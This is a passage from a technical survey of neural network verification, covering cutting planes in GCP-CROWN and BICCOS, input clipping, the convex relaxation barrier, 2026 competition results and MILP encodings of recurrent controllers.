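where z, a and δ list the inputs, outputs and binary variables of neurons in all hidden layers, and h, g and r are vectors of coefficients. The constraint needs no particular structure and can mix neurons from any layers.

Each cut gets a multiplier γ ≥ 0, and the program adds γ(h·z + g·a + r·δ − d) to the expression it is minimising. This term is never positive where the cut holds, so the result is still a lower bound. In the backward pass, γh changes the coefficients of the neurons' inputs, γg changes those of their outputs, and −γd is added to the constant. The split zj ≤ 0 is one of the simplest cuts, in which h has a single entry of 1 and everything else is zero, so β-CROWN is a special case of GCP-CROWN.

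In the running example, the constraint y1 ≤ x2, found earlier with the method of Anderson and colleagues, is a suitable cut. Since x2 is half the sum of the two neurons' inputs, the cut has the required form. To bound p from above, the program minimises −p = y2 − y1. Adding γ(y1 − x2) with γ = 1 cancels y1, leaving

(x1 + x2) − x2 = x1 ≥ 0.

So p is at most 0, its exact maximum, without branching. A smaller multiplier γ, between 0 and 1, gives the looser bound p ≤ 0.5(1 − γ), which falls steadily from the 0.5 that CROWN gave as γ increases.

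Cuts that contain δ need one more step. Suppose a neuron's output a has coefficient −w in the expression, with w positive, so the program needs an upper limit on a. The big-M encoding provides two, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Give the second a weight π between 0 and w, and the first the remaining w − π. If r is the cut's coefficient for this neuron's δ, then

−wa + γrδ ≥ −π(z − l) + (γr − (w − π)u − πl)δ.

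The coefficient of δ is zero when π = (wu − γr)/(u − l), and the program can then continue with z alone. Without a cut, γr is zero and π = wu/(u − l), which gives CROWN's upper line. If the formula puts π outside the range from 0 to w, the program uses the nearer endpoint and sets δ to 0 or 1, whichever makes the right-hand side lower. These steps are simple arithmetic on each neuron, so they run on the GPU with the rest of the pass.

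The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, because Gurobi does not let users export its cuts. Zhang and colleagues turn off CPLEX's branching and run it on the CPU while the search runs on the GPU. At each iteration, the program collects any new cuts that are ready, and if there are none, it continues as β-CROWN without waiting. CPLEX works on the original problem, before any splits, so its cuts are valid in every case of the search.

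Running branch and bound alongside CPLEX changed the best order of work. Most verifiers take the case with the lowest bound first, but when GCP-CROWN has more cases than fit in one batch, it starts with those closest to being proved. These often need few cuts or none, and the harder cases can be left until CPLEX has found stronger cuts. For the same reason, GCP-CROWN starts with the incorrect label that is easiest to rule out.

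GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties of oval20. On the Base network, the cuts reduced the mean time from 118 to 4.1 seconds, mostly by solving three hard properties that had timed out without them. Those timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds. On the Deep network, where neither method timed out, the mean time fell only from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds, and the number of branches rose from 41 to 111.

The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 properties, at least three of them false. GCP-CROWN proved 23 according to the results table, or 22 according to the text, while α,β-CROWN had proved 11 in the 2021 competition. On a benchmark of residual networks, whose layers branch and rejoin, the number proved rose from 58 to 63 out of 72. The earlier figures come from older code run on the competition's machines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cuts.

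### α-CROWN + MIP for small networks

The MILP solver can also do the whole search. In α-CROWN + MIP, Zhang and colleagues give Gurobi the big-M encoding with bounds from α-CROWN, and Gurobi branches and adds its own cuts.

This simple combination proved 15 properties on oval21, four more than any entrant in the 2021 competition. It also solved every property on the Wide network of oval20, where β-CROWN timed out on two. It was slower, however, taking 204 seconds on average compared with 78 for β-CROWN.

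It falls behind on larger networks. On CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, it verified 27 percent of the images within a 600-second limit, compared with 46.5 percent for β-CROWN. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues excluded three competition benchmarks of small fully connected networks from their experiments because MILP solvers can solve them directly.

On small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80 percent of the time budget tightening some of the hidden-layer bounds by solving MILPs, then ran β-CROWN for the remaining time. They found that the tighter bounds helped. Like LayerABS, this method relies on MILPs for the bounds, but it runs the final search on the GPU. In 2026, α,β-CROWN still needed a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

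### Cuts from branches already proved

On large networks, CPLEX may return no cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, which takes cuts from the branch-and-bound search rather than from the solver. BICCOS is now part of α,β-CROWN.

Suppose the search proves the rule whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

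δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

In general, the cut forbids the combination of decisions that led to the proved case. If P is the set of neurons that were on in that case and N is the set that were off, the cut requires the sum of δ over P minus the sum of δ over N to be at most |P| − 1.

Unlike the solver's cuts, this one may well remove valid inputs. The search has already shown that no input that turns both neurons off breaks the rule, so the cut removes all such inputs. Cuts of this kind are therefore safe for deciding whether a counterexample exists, but the minimum margin over the remaining inputs may be higher than the network's true minimum.

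An inferred cut can't help in the tree it came from until BICCOS shortens it. Every case still open differs from the proved one in at least one decision, so it already satisfies the cut. For example, if neuron 1 is on, δ1 = 1 and the cut holds automatically.

BICCOS strengthens a cut by looking for splits that were unnecessary for the proof. It scores each split by how much the bound rose when the search made it, then marks for removal the low-scoring splits whose multipliers are zero. It cancels those splits and computes the bound again. If the rule still holds with neuron 3 off and neuron 1 undecided, the cut becomes δ3 ≥ 1, which applies whether neuron 1 is on or off. BICCOS repeats this until the proof fails. It also merges cuts where possible. For instance, δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 ≤ δ2 together mean that δ1 must be 0.

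Cuts with few variables come most easily from cases near the top of the tree, so BICCOS explores the tree level by level. Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others, where it can help prove further cases and produce more cuts. After a short time limit, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

GCP-CROWN also needed a change, because splitting a neuron makes its δ a constant, and the original formulas did not allow for constants inside a cut. Rewriting every cut for every case would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues extended the backward pass to let all cases share one set of cuts. In the extended pass, a fixed δ contributes either γr or nothing to the bound.

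SMT solvers had used a related idea for years. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex and Planet learn combinations of splits that cannot lead to a counterexample, and use them to skip branches. A cut made from such a combination also tightens the relaxation, even before the search has split any of the neurons involved.

Zhou and colleagues reran all the methods in the table to compare the kinds of cuts. The table gives the number of instances proved, calculated from their percentages. The last column is the default mode of BICCOS, in which the problem's size determines whether the solver's cuts and the shallow trees are added.

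| Benchmark | Instances | No cuts | Solver's cuts | Inferred cuts | Default mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 26 |
| CNN-A-Mix (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 85 | 95 | 94 | 97 |
| CNN-B-Adv (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 95 | 98 | 104 | 109 |
| cifar100 | 200 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 125 |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 140 |

The solver's cuts were better than the inferred ones on oval22 and about as good on CNN-A-Mix. On the two largest benchmarks, whose networks have between 14 and 32 million parameters, the solver's cuts made no useful difference, and inferred cuts proved only five or six more instances than β-CROWN without cuts. Attacks on cifar100 left up to 168 instances that might be provable. No method in the comparison could prove the last 43 of these, though at least some of them are probably true.

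### Clipping the input box and the neuron ranges

The cuts and multipliers described so far mainly tighten the final margin. The hidden-layer bounds normally keep their initial values, although Bunel and colleagues had shown how much it helps to recompute them for each subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* makes this practical by reusing linear functions that bound propagation has already computed.

Suppose a case requires zj ≤ 0. Backward substitution has already given a linear function of the inputs, g·x + h, that is never larger than zj, so every input in the case must satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. When the search splits the input box instead of the ReLUs, the rule itself provides a similar constraint, because a counterexample must have a margin of at most zero.

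The faster of the two algorithms, relaxed clipping, uses such a constraint to shrink the input box. For each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for that input's limit. This takes one formula per input and needs no solver. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds over the smaller box. In one example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per sub-problem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new bound propagation.

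In the running example, take the rule that p never exceeds 0.25. Linear propagation gave p ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, so an input that breaks the rule must satisfy

1.5x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 0.25.

With x2 = 0, x1 can be at most 1/6, and with x1 = 0, x2 can be at most 0.5. The unit square shrinks to a rectangle with one twelfth of its area. There, x2 − x1 lies between −1/6 and 0.5, and the new upper line gives

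p ≤ 0.125 − 1.75x1 − 0.25x2 ≤ 0.125.

Any counterexample would have to lie in this rectangle and have p above 0.25, which is impossible. This proves the rule without splitting a neuron or solving an LP.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself instead of replacing it with a smaller box. In the same example, it asks how large the second neuron's input, x1 + x2, can be when 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 0.25. The smaller box gives 2/3. Attaching a multiplier β to the constraint gives the upper bound

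x1 + x2 − β(1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.25),

maximised over the unit square. As β grows, this maximum changes direction only where the coefficient of an input reaches zero, at β = 2/3 for x1 and β = 2 for x2. At β = 2 the expression is 0.5 − 2x1, so the bound is 0.5, which is exact.

With a single constraint, the program finds the best β by sorting these breakpoints, even with thousands of inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a comparison during the search, one round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even when limited to ten iterations per LP, and its bounds were about as accurate.

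Clipping reduced the number of sub-problems by up to 96 percent across a range of benchmarks, though typical reductions were smaller. *Clip-and-Verify* also proved more properties on several competition benchmarks, and it was part of the α,β-CROWN version that won the 2025 competition.

### Beyond neural networks

The same approach also works on problems that contain no neural network. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to nonlinear programs, whose objective and constraints may include products, quotients, exponentials and trigonometric functions. GEAR replaces each operation with linear bounds, propagates them backward on the GPU and splits the box of allowed values. Unlike a verifier, it has to find the best point that satisfies all the constraints, so it runs a separate search for good feasible points.

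A small example from the paper, minimising x between 0 and 1 subject to x ≥ 0.5, shows why the bound must include the constraints. A bound that ignores the constraint stays at 0 for every box containing 0, however finely the search divides the range. Adding (0.5 − x) to the objective, with a multiplier of 1, gives a bound of exactly 0.5 without dividing the range at all.

GEAR solved 421 of 505 benchmark problems within 180 seconds each, compared with 401 for Gurobi, the best of the six established solvers tested. GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, but missed 18 that Gurobi solved. It also solved 16 problems that none of the six solvers did, all of which contained exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. As in network verification, each bound is looser than an LP would give, but GEAR makes up for this by processing many boxes at once. It works best on highly nonlinear problems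 with a small or moderate number of variables. It does not accept integer variables, so it cannot solve the MILP encoding of a network.

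## Choosing between a fast incomplete check and a complete one

In the running example, CROWN, α-CROWN and the LP relaxation all gave the bound p ≤ 0.5, although the true maximum of p is 0. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains why the three bounds agree. A large family of fast methods can never give a better bound than one particular LP. If a rule needs a better bound, no tuning of those methods will prove it, and the user has to add stronger constraints, split the problem or call a MILP solver.

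### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly belong to the family of methods that relax one ReLU at a time and limit its output only by convex constraints on its own input z, which lies between l and u. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph over that interval, so an LP with a triangle for every unstable neuron gives the tightest bound the family can reach. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

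Some methods start from the exact network equations instead. They attach a multiplier to each equation, add the products to the margin, and minimise the sum while every neuron varies freely within its range. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give exactly the LP's value, even though these methods never replace a ReLU with a triangle.

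The barrier depends on the hidden-layer bounds l and u as well as on the triangles, so α-CROWN can beat an LP that uses poor values of l and u. Salman and colleagues computed the barrier itself by solving two LPs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before solving the final LPs. α-CROWN can't beat this version because every l and u in it is already the tightest the family allows.

The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives limits on the share of MNIST test images on which a network fails, meaning that it misclassifies the image or that a counterexample exists in the box. The lower limit comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that lowers the margin and returns it to the box if it leaves.

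| Training | ε | PGD: at least | MILP: at most | Best LP: at most | Fast propagation: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On a bound derived from an LP | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the second network, the best LP lowered the upper limit by about 10 percentage points compared with fast propagation. The MILP solver, given an hour per image, lowered it by another 27 points. So at least 27 percent of the images are safe, but no method in the family can prove it. On the third network, the LP came within three points of the exact answer. The barrier matters most for networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify.

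### Constraints that get past the barrier

A method can fall outside the family and still treat neurons one at a time if its constraints use a neuron's inputs separately instead of only their combination z, as y1 ≤ x2 did in the running example. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a fast propagation method on such constraints, and in its experiments that method verified more than the best possible method inside the family.

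A multi-neuron relaxation constrains the outputs of several neurons together. Suppose two neurons have inputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 and outputs a1 and a2, where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. Separate triangle relaxations allow a1 + a2 to reach 3, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The true maximum is 2, which the joint constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 2 enforces.

Adding more joint constraints does not make a relaxation complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* for relaxations far stronger than any practical one. In their first theorem, the relaxation handles one layer at a time, counting linear maps and ReLU steps as separate layers. For each layer, it finds the smallest convex region containing every possible pair of input and output. They show that for any convex polytope of inputs larger than a single point, and any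 error T, however large, there is a ReLU network for which the computed lower bound is at least T below the true minimum.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pair (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but when both numbers are positive, their sum is at most 1. The pair therefore never reaches (1, 1), and the network's smallest output is 1. However, (1, 1) is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex region containing those two points also contains (1, 1). The later layers map (1, 1) to 0, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can return a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000.

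The second theorem extends this conclusion to relaxations that handle blocks of consecutive layers jointly, as long as each block covers a fixed fraction of the network below 100 percent. Mao and colleagues prove this by taking a network like the one above and inserting layers that copy their input unchanged between its two halves, until no block can include layers from both. A relaxation that covers all the layers in one block is always exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

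Both theorems rule out a complete verifier that relies on a fixed convex relaxation and never splits the problem. The network in each theorem depends on the relaxation and on T, so the theorems don't imply that a given relaxation fails on a given network, and many networks cause no such failure.

Mao and colleagues also show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version on which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Constructing that version requires the exact minimum and maximum of the output, which the verifier is meant to compute, so this is not yet a practical method.

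Joint constraints may be more useful inside branch and bound. If the search must split ReLUs until its bounds are exact, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more final cases than a single-neuron relaxation when each uses its worst splitting order. In one example, it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. This comparison assumes that the single-neuron search keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, whereas a real verifier discards a case as soon as its lower bound is positive. It also doesn't measure the time each case takes. Mao and colleagues write that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations to bound their cases, but GCP-CROWN's cuts link neurons in different layers.

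### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Joint constraints for every neuron take a long time to compute, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. Their method runs DeepPoly, then picks neurons using a score adapted from those that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split. It considers weighted sums of the chosen neurons' outputs, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two of them non-zero. Two neurons give 4 such sums and three give 20. For each sum, the method finds a limit under every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest, which is valid for all the combinations. It then solves LPs with the new constraints to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, and can repeat the process up to ten times.

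In a small example with five hidden neurons, DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, so it can't prove that the output is nonnegative. Adding eight constraints that link two of the neurons narrows the range to between 0.1 and 26.1, which proves that the output is never negative.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. They used the method only for the initial bounds and used DeepPoly for the bounds during the search, because repeating the method there would have taken too long.

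| Initial bounds | Queries settled, out of 344 | Average time per settled query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Each row averages only the queries that version settled, so the averages cover different sets of queries. The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the partial method settled 98 of 100 queries and DeepPoly settled 33. On dozens of easier queries, DeepPoly was faster because the extra constraints weren't needed. On one network that includes multiplication and softmax, constraining nearly all neurons worked best and settled all 36 queries, while the partial method settled 29.

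The results show what the method adds to Marabou on dual-core machines without a GPU. They don't compare it with α,β-CROWN, and none of the six networks used only ordinary ReLUs. The method seems most worth trying when the initial bounds are almost tight enough to prove the property.

### What completeness bought in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition compared complete and incomplete tools in a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Each instance consisted of a network, a rule and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues let every team choose one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One had 64 processor threads and no GPU, and the other two had fewer threads and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools used the machine with 32 threads and an A10G GPU, while SuperSimple, nnenum and SobolBox ran without a GPU.

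On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so the highest possible total is 2,400. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. The organisers gave no bonus for speed.

| Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 24 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
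| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 25 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 24 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 11 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 17 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The figure of 25 for Vibecheck comes from the organisers, although the track had only 24 benchmarks. Total scores favour tools that enter every benchmark. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier still in development, finished seventh but averaged 91 points on the 11 benchmarks it entered, while PyRAT finished third with an average of about 76 over all 24.

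Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, MILP solving and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. It scored within 3 percent of the winner and settled 56 fewer instances. Its lowest scores were 55.5 on vision transformers and 61.1 on traffic-sign networks.

SuperSimple combines a PGD attack with CROWN and α-CROWN, without a complete method. It settled about half as many instances as the winner, and produced 85 percent as many counterexamples but only 27 percent as many proofs.

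Part of this difference comes from benchmarks where SuperSimple has no results. On the 16 benchmarks where the organisers list results for both tools, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,087 counterexamples and 1,607 proofs, so the benefit of completeness was mostly additional proofs. A single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, safeNLP, supplied 662 of the counterexamples for each tool, so the near-tie on counterexamples is weaker evidence about the other benchmarks.

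The value of a complete search also varies greatly from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware | Classify malware | 120 | 121 |
| cora | Classify small images | 21 | 25 |
| dist_shift | Classify distorted digits | 53 | 64 |
| acasxu | Issue turn advisories | 54 | 139 |
| linearizenn | Approximate a controller | 14 | 59 |
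| nn4sys | Support computer systems | 26 | 194 |
| cifar100 | Classify images | 0 | 127 |
| tinyimagenet | Classify images | 0 | 139 |

On malbeware, a user who relied on fast bounds alone would have missed one proof in 121. The zeros in the last two rows are harder to interpret because SuperSimple may have run out of time before it finished computing its bounds. Those networks have millions of parameters, the average time limit was about 100 seconds, and SuperSimple had no GPU. Running it on a GPU would show how many of these proofs need splitting.

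### Complete verifiers also run out of time

A complete verifier can fail to finish even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the challenging certified training benchmark, trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, or about 5 percent.

| Data set and ε | Network | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
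|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These timeouts leave open which network in the first two rows is more robust. The standard network appears more robust by almost six points, but if the property held in every timed-out check, the wide network would reach 74.61 percent and the standard one 72.62 percent.

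For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of the checks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple settled 11, all by finding counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, led even though Kaulen had picked the hard instances by its running times, which put it at a disadvantage.

### A procedure for choosing

The first step is a PGD attack, which needs only a few dozen runs of the network from each of several starting points. If the attack finds a counterexample, the check ends. Otherwise, the lowest margin it reached is still useful as an upper bound on the true minimum.

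A failed attack is weak evidence that the rule holds. In SoundnessBench, a competition benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples from this kind of search, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. But PGD missed very few of the known failures in the second row of the table from Salman and colleagues, where it found failures on 15.86 percent of the images and the MILP solver found them on 16.25 percent.

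The second step is to run CROWN and then α-CROWN. If the lower bound on the margin is not positive, the user should record it and count the unstable neurons. Suppose the attack reached a margin of 0.3. If the lower bound is −0.05, a few splits or cuts may be enough. If it is −20, the search will probably be long, so tighter hidden-layer bounds are worth trying first. Once further steps of α-CROWN stop raising the bound, it may be close to the convex relaxation barrier.

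An incomplete check is enough for a user who wants a guaranteed minimum for the share of robust images, because counting every "unknown" as a failure still gives a valid figure, though it may be low. A user who needs an answer about one particular controller has to follow an "unknown" with a complete method. The table suggests where to start.

| Inputs | Unstable neurons | Hardware | Method to try first |
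|---|---|---|---|
| About ten or fewer | Any number | Any, preferably a GPU | Split the input box and bound each piece by propagation |
| Many | Up to a few hundred | Many processor threads | MILP with α-CROWN bounds, tightening the deepest layers |
| Many | More than a few hundred | GPU | Branch and bound on ReLUs, with split multipliers and cuts |
| Many | More than a few hundred | No GPU | MILP in stages, with a time limit on each solver call |

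The number of inputs is the first thing to consider, because even a large network can have few. The competition's image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary, and Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each settled 20 of the 21 instances. When there are few inputs, splitting the input box can make up for loose bounds. Agate, which uses plain intervals but splits the box, proved 85 ACAS Xu properties, while SuperSimple proved 54 with much tighter bounds and no splitting. Agate also ran on a GPU, which accounts for some of the difference. PyRAT similarly splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

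The boundary at a few hundred unstable neurons is only a rough guide, as MIPVerify's uneven running times showed. The ordinarily trained network in Salman and colleagues' experiments had only 200 neurons, yet the MILP solver left 28 percent of the images undecided at ε = 0.03 after an hour per image. Better initial bounds, such as those from α-CROWN, which did not exist in 2019, might have reduced that share. A user with many instances should try both MILP and branch and bound on a small sample before committing to either.

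Some problems don't need a GPU. nnenum, which computes sets of reachable values and solves LPs on CPUs, settled all 62 instances of an aircraft maintenance benchmark and all 60 instances of linearizenn. PyRAT placed third without a GPU in the 2025 contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It placed third again in 2026, with a GPU and against a larger field.

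### Why small studies can favour MILP

In the tests of LayerABS by Xu and colleagues, a MILP-based verifier timed out less often than β-CROWN, by up to 40 percentage points. In the competition, both leading tools search mainly on a GPU. These results are compatible because the tests differed in almost everything that affects the choice.

The LayerABS networks were small enough for a solver to use binary variables effectively, and they gave a GPU less work to do in parallel. On the competition's 138-million-parameter image network, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, while an exact MILP encoding of the whole network would be far too large to solve in practice. The time limits also differed. LayerABS allowed 2,000 seconds per image, while the competition's regular track allowed an average of 141 seconds per instance. A method that spends several minutes tightening bounds can therefore beat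 its rivals under the LayerABS limit but lose to them under the competition's.

The settings mattered too. Xu and colleagues ran β-CROWN with its defaults, whereas competition teams choose their own tools' parameters. The teams also influence which problems count, since a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of them vote for it. Most teams build tools for GPUs.

Both leading tools in the competition still include MILP solving, so the results are not evidence that MILP is obsolete. Ladner and colleagues report results for each tool as a whole, so readers can't tell how many of the winner's 3,164 answers came from the MILP solver.

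## Recurrent networks over a fixed number of steps

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, one input per time step, and carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. Its output can therefore depend on every input so far, whereas a feed-forward network's output depends only on the current input. Over a fixed number of steps, an RNN built from ReLUs is still piecewise linear, so bound propagation and MILP both apply. Verification becomes harder as the number of steps grows, because each step acts as another set of layers that loosens the bounds and adds binary variables.

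### The hidden state

A recurrent layer computes

h(t) = ReLU(Wx·x(t) + Wh·h(t−1) + b),

where x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the hidden state. The matrices Wx and Wh and the bias b are the same at every step, and h(0) is usually zero. Further layers turn h(t) into an output.

Most work on verifying these networks treats them as controllers in a closed loop. At each step, the controller receives an observation of its environment and outputs an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The rules to be verified therefore involve time. For example, a cart must be within 10 units of the start of its track after five steps, or a pendulum must come upright within 20 steps. A rule that covers a limited number of steps unfolds into linear conditions on the state at particular steps, and one MILP can contain them all. Rules about all future time need other tools, such as inductive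 invariants.

### Unrolling

The most direct approach is unrolling, which copies the recurrent layer once per time step to obtain a feed-forward network. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, prove that the copy and the original give the same output on every input sequence of the chosen length. For two steps with zero bias and h(0) = 0, the copy computes

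h(1) = ReLU(Wx·x(1))

h(2) = ReLU(Wx·x(2) + Wh·h(1)).

Its input is the whole sequence, x(1) and x(2) together, so any verifier for feed-forward networks can check it.

An ordinary feed-forward network takes all its inputs at the first layer, so the unrolled network has to carry x(2) forward until the second step. Akintunde and colleagues try two ways of doing this. "Input on start" multiplies every input by Wx immediately and carries the products, while "input on demand" carries the raw inputs. The neurons that carry these numbers must be linear, because a ReLU would replace negative values with zero. The test controller, for a pendulum, had 2 inputs per step and 16 hidden units, so input on demand carried 2 numbers for each future step and input on start carried 16. For a check over eight steps, the MILPs had 4,970 variables with input on demand and 11,130 with input on start. The solver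 took about 0.7 seconds on the smaller MILPs and between 240 and 693 seconds on the larger ones. In 5 of the 32 comparisons, all over two or three steps, input on demand was slower, although the paper describes it as better in every case.

In a closed loop, both versions repeat a lot of work. The controller acts at every step, and its action at step n depends on all n observations so far. The procedure adds a separate unrolling of length n for each action, so an eight-step check contains 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer.

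### Carrying the hidden state inside the MILP

Eight copies of the recurrent layer are enough for eight steps if each step reuses the hidden state from the previous step. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) encodes the layer this way. The hidden state at each step has its own variables in the MILP, and the constraints for h(t) refer to the variables for h(t−1). Each ReLU still uses the big-M encoding, so the program remains exact. The method also handles networks with several recurrent layers.

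The later paper by Hosseini and colleagues extends this encoding to several agents and to richer rules, and calls it recursive MILP. If the description of the whole system needs m binary variables, the program for t steps needs at most (t + 1)m, so the number of variables grows only linearly with t. The number of on/off patterns can still grow exponentially with t, so the solver also needs bounds.

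### Bounds carried through time

Hosseini and colleagues obtain these bounds with a method they call bound propagation through time. It starts from a box that contains every initial state of the environment and every initial value of the controller's memory. Interval or linear propagation then computes bounds through one complete step, which consists of the observation, the action, the memory update and the environment's response. The resulting box is the starting point for the next step.

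If every point in the last box satisfies the rule, the rule is proved. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". (The published pseudocode compares only two corners of the box, which is not enough for every rule.)

If the bounds fail to prove the rule, the verifier still uses them to remove the binary variables of stable neurons before the solver starts, as in a feed-forward network. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting, although the method they describe fixes neurons in advance and leaves the splitting to the solver. Each neuron has a separate range at each step, so it may be stable at step 1 and unstable at step 6, in which case it needs a binary variable at step 6 but not at step 1.

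The verifier runs bound propagation first. It solves the recursive MILP, with the stable ReLUs already fixed, only if the bounds do not determine whether the property holds.

### The running example over time

In its original form, the running example ends in a recurrent neuron that adds p to a running total and applies a ReLU:

z(t) = ReLU(p(t) + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

At each step the network receives new values of x1 and x2 from the unit square and computes p(t) = y1 − y2 from them. z(t) must never exceed 2.

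Interval propagation bounds p between −2 and 1. The input of the recurrent neuron at step 1 therefore lies between −2 and 1, and z(1) between 0 and 1. At step 2 the input lies between −2 and 2, so z(2) is at most 2. The upper bound rises by 1 at every step. Linear propagation gave p ≤ 0.5, so its bound on z rises by 0.5 at every step. But p never exceeds 0, so z is 0 at every step.

| Step t | Intervals: z(t) at most | Linear bounds: z(t) at most | True maximum |
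|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Interval bounds prove the rule for steps 1 and 2 but fail at step 3, while linear bounds prove it through step 4. A tighter bound on p would only delay the failure unless it were exact. With p ≤ 0.01, for instance, the bound on z would exceed 2 at step 201.

The recursive MILP gives an exact answer for step 3. It contains three copies of the network, with six inputs and nine ReLUs in total. Interval bounds show that y2 is always on, which removes three binary variables and leaves six, one for y1 and one for z at each step.

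Solving one smaller MILP makes all six binary variables unnecessary. This MILP maximises p using one binary variable, and its optimal value is 0. Since the weights and the range of the inputs are the same at every step, p is at most 0 at every step. The input of z(1) is p(1), so z(1) = 0. The input of z(2) is then p(2) + 0, which is also at most 0, and the same reasoning shows that every later copy of the recurrent neuron is off. The copies of y1 are still unstable, but they no longer affect the output, so their binary variables can be removed as well.

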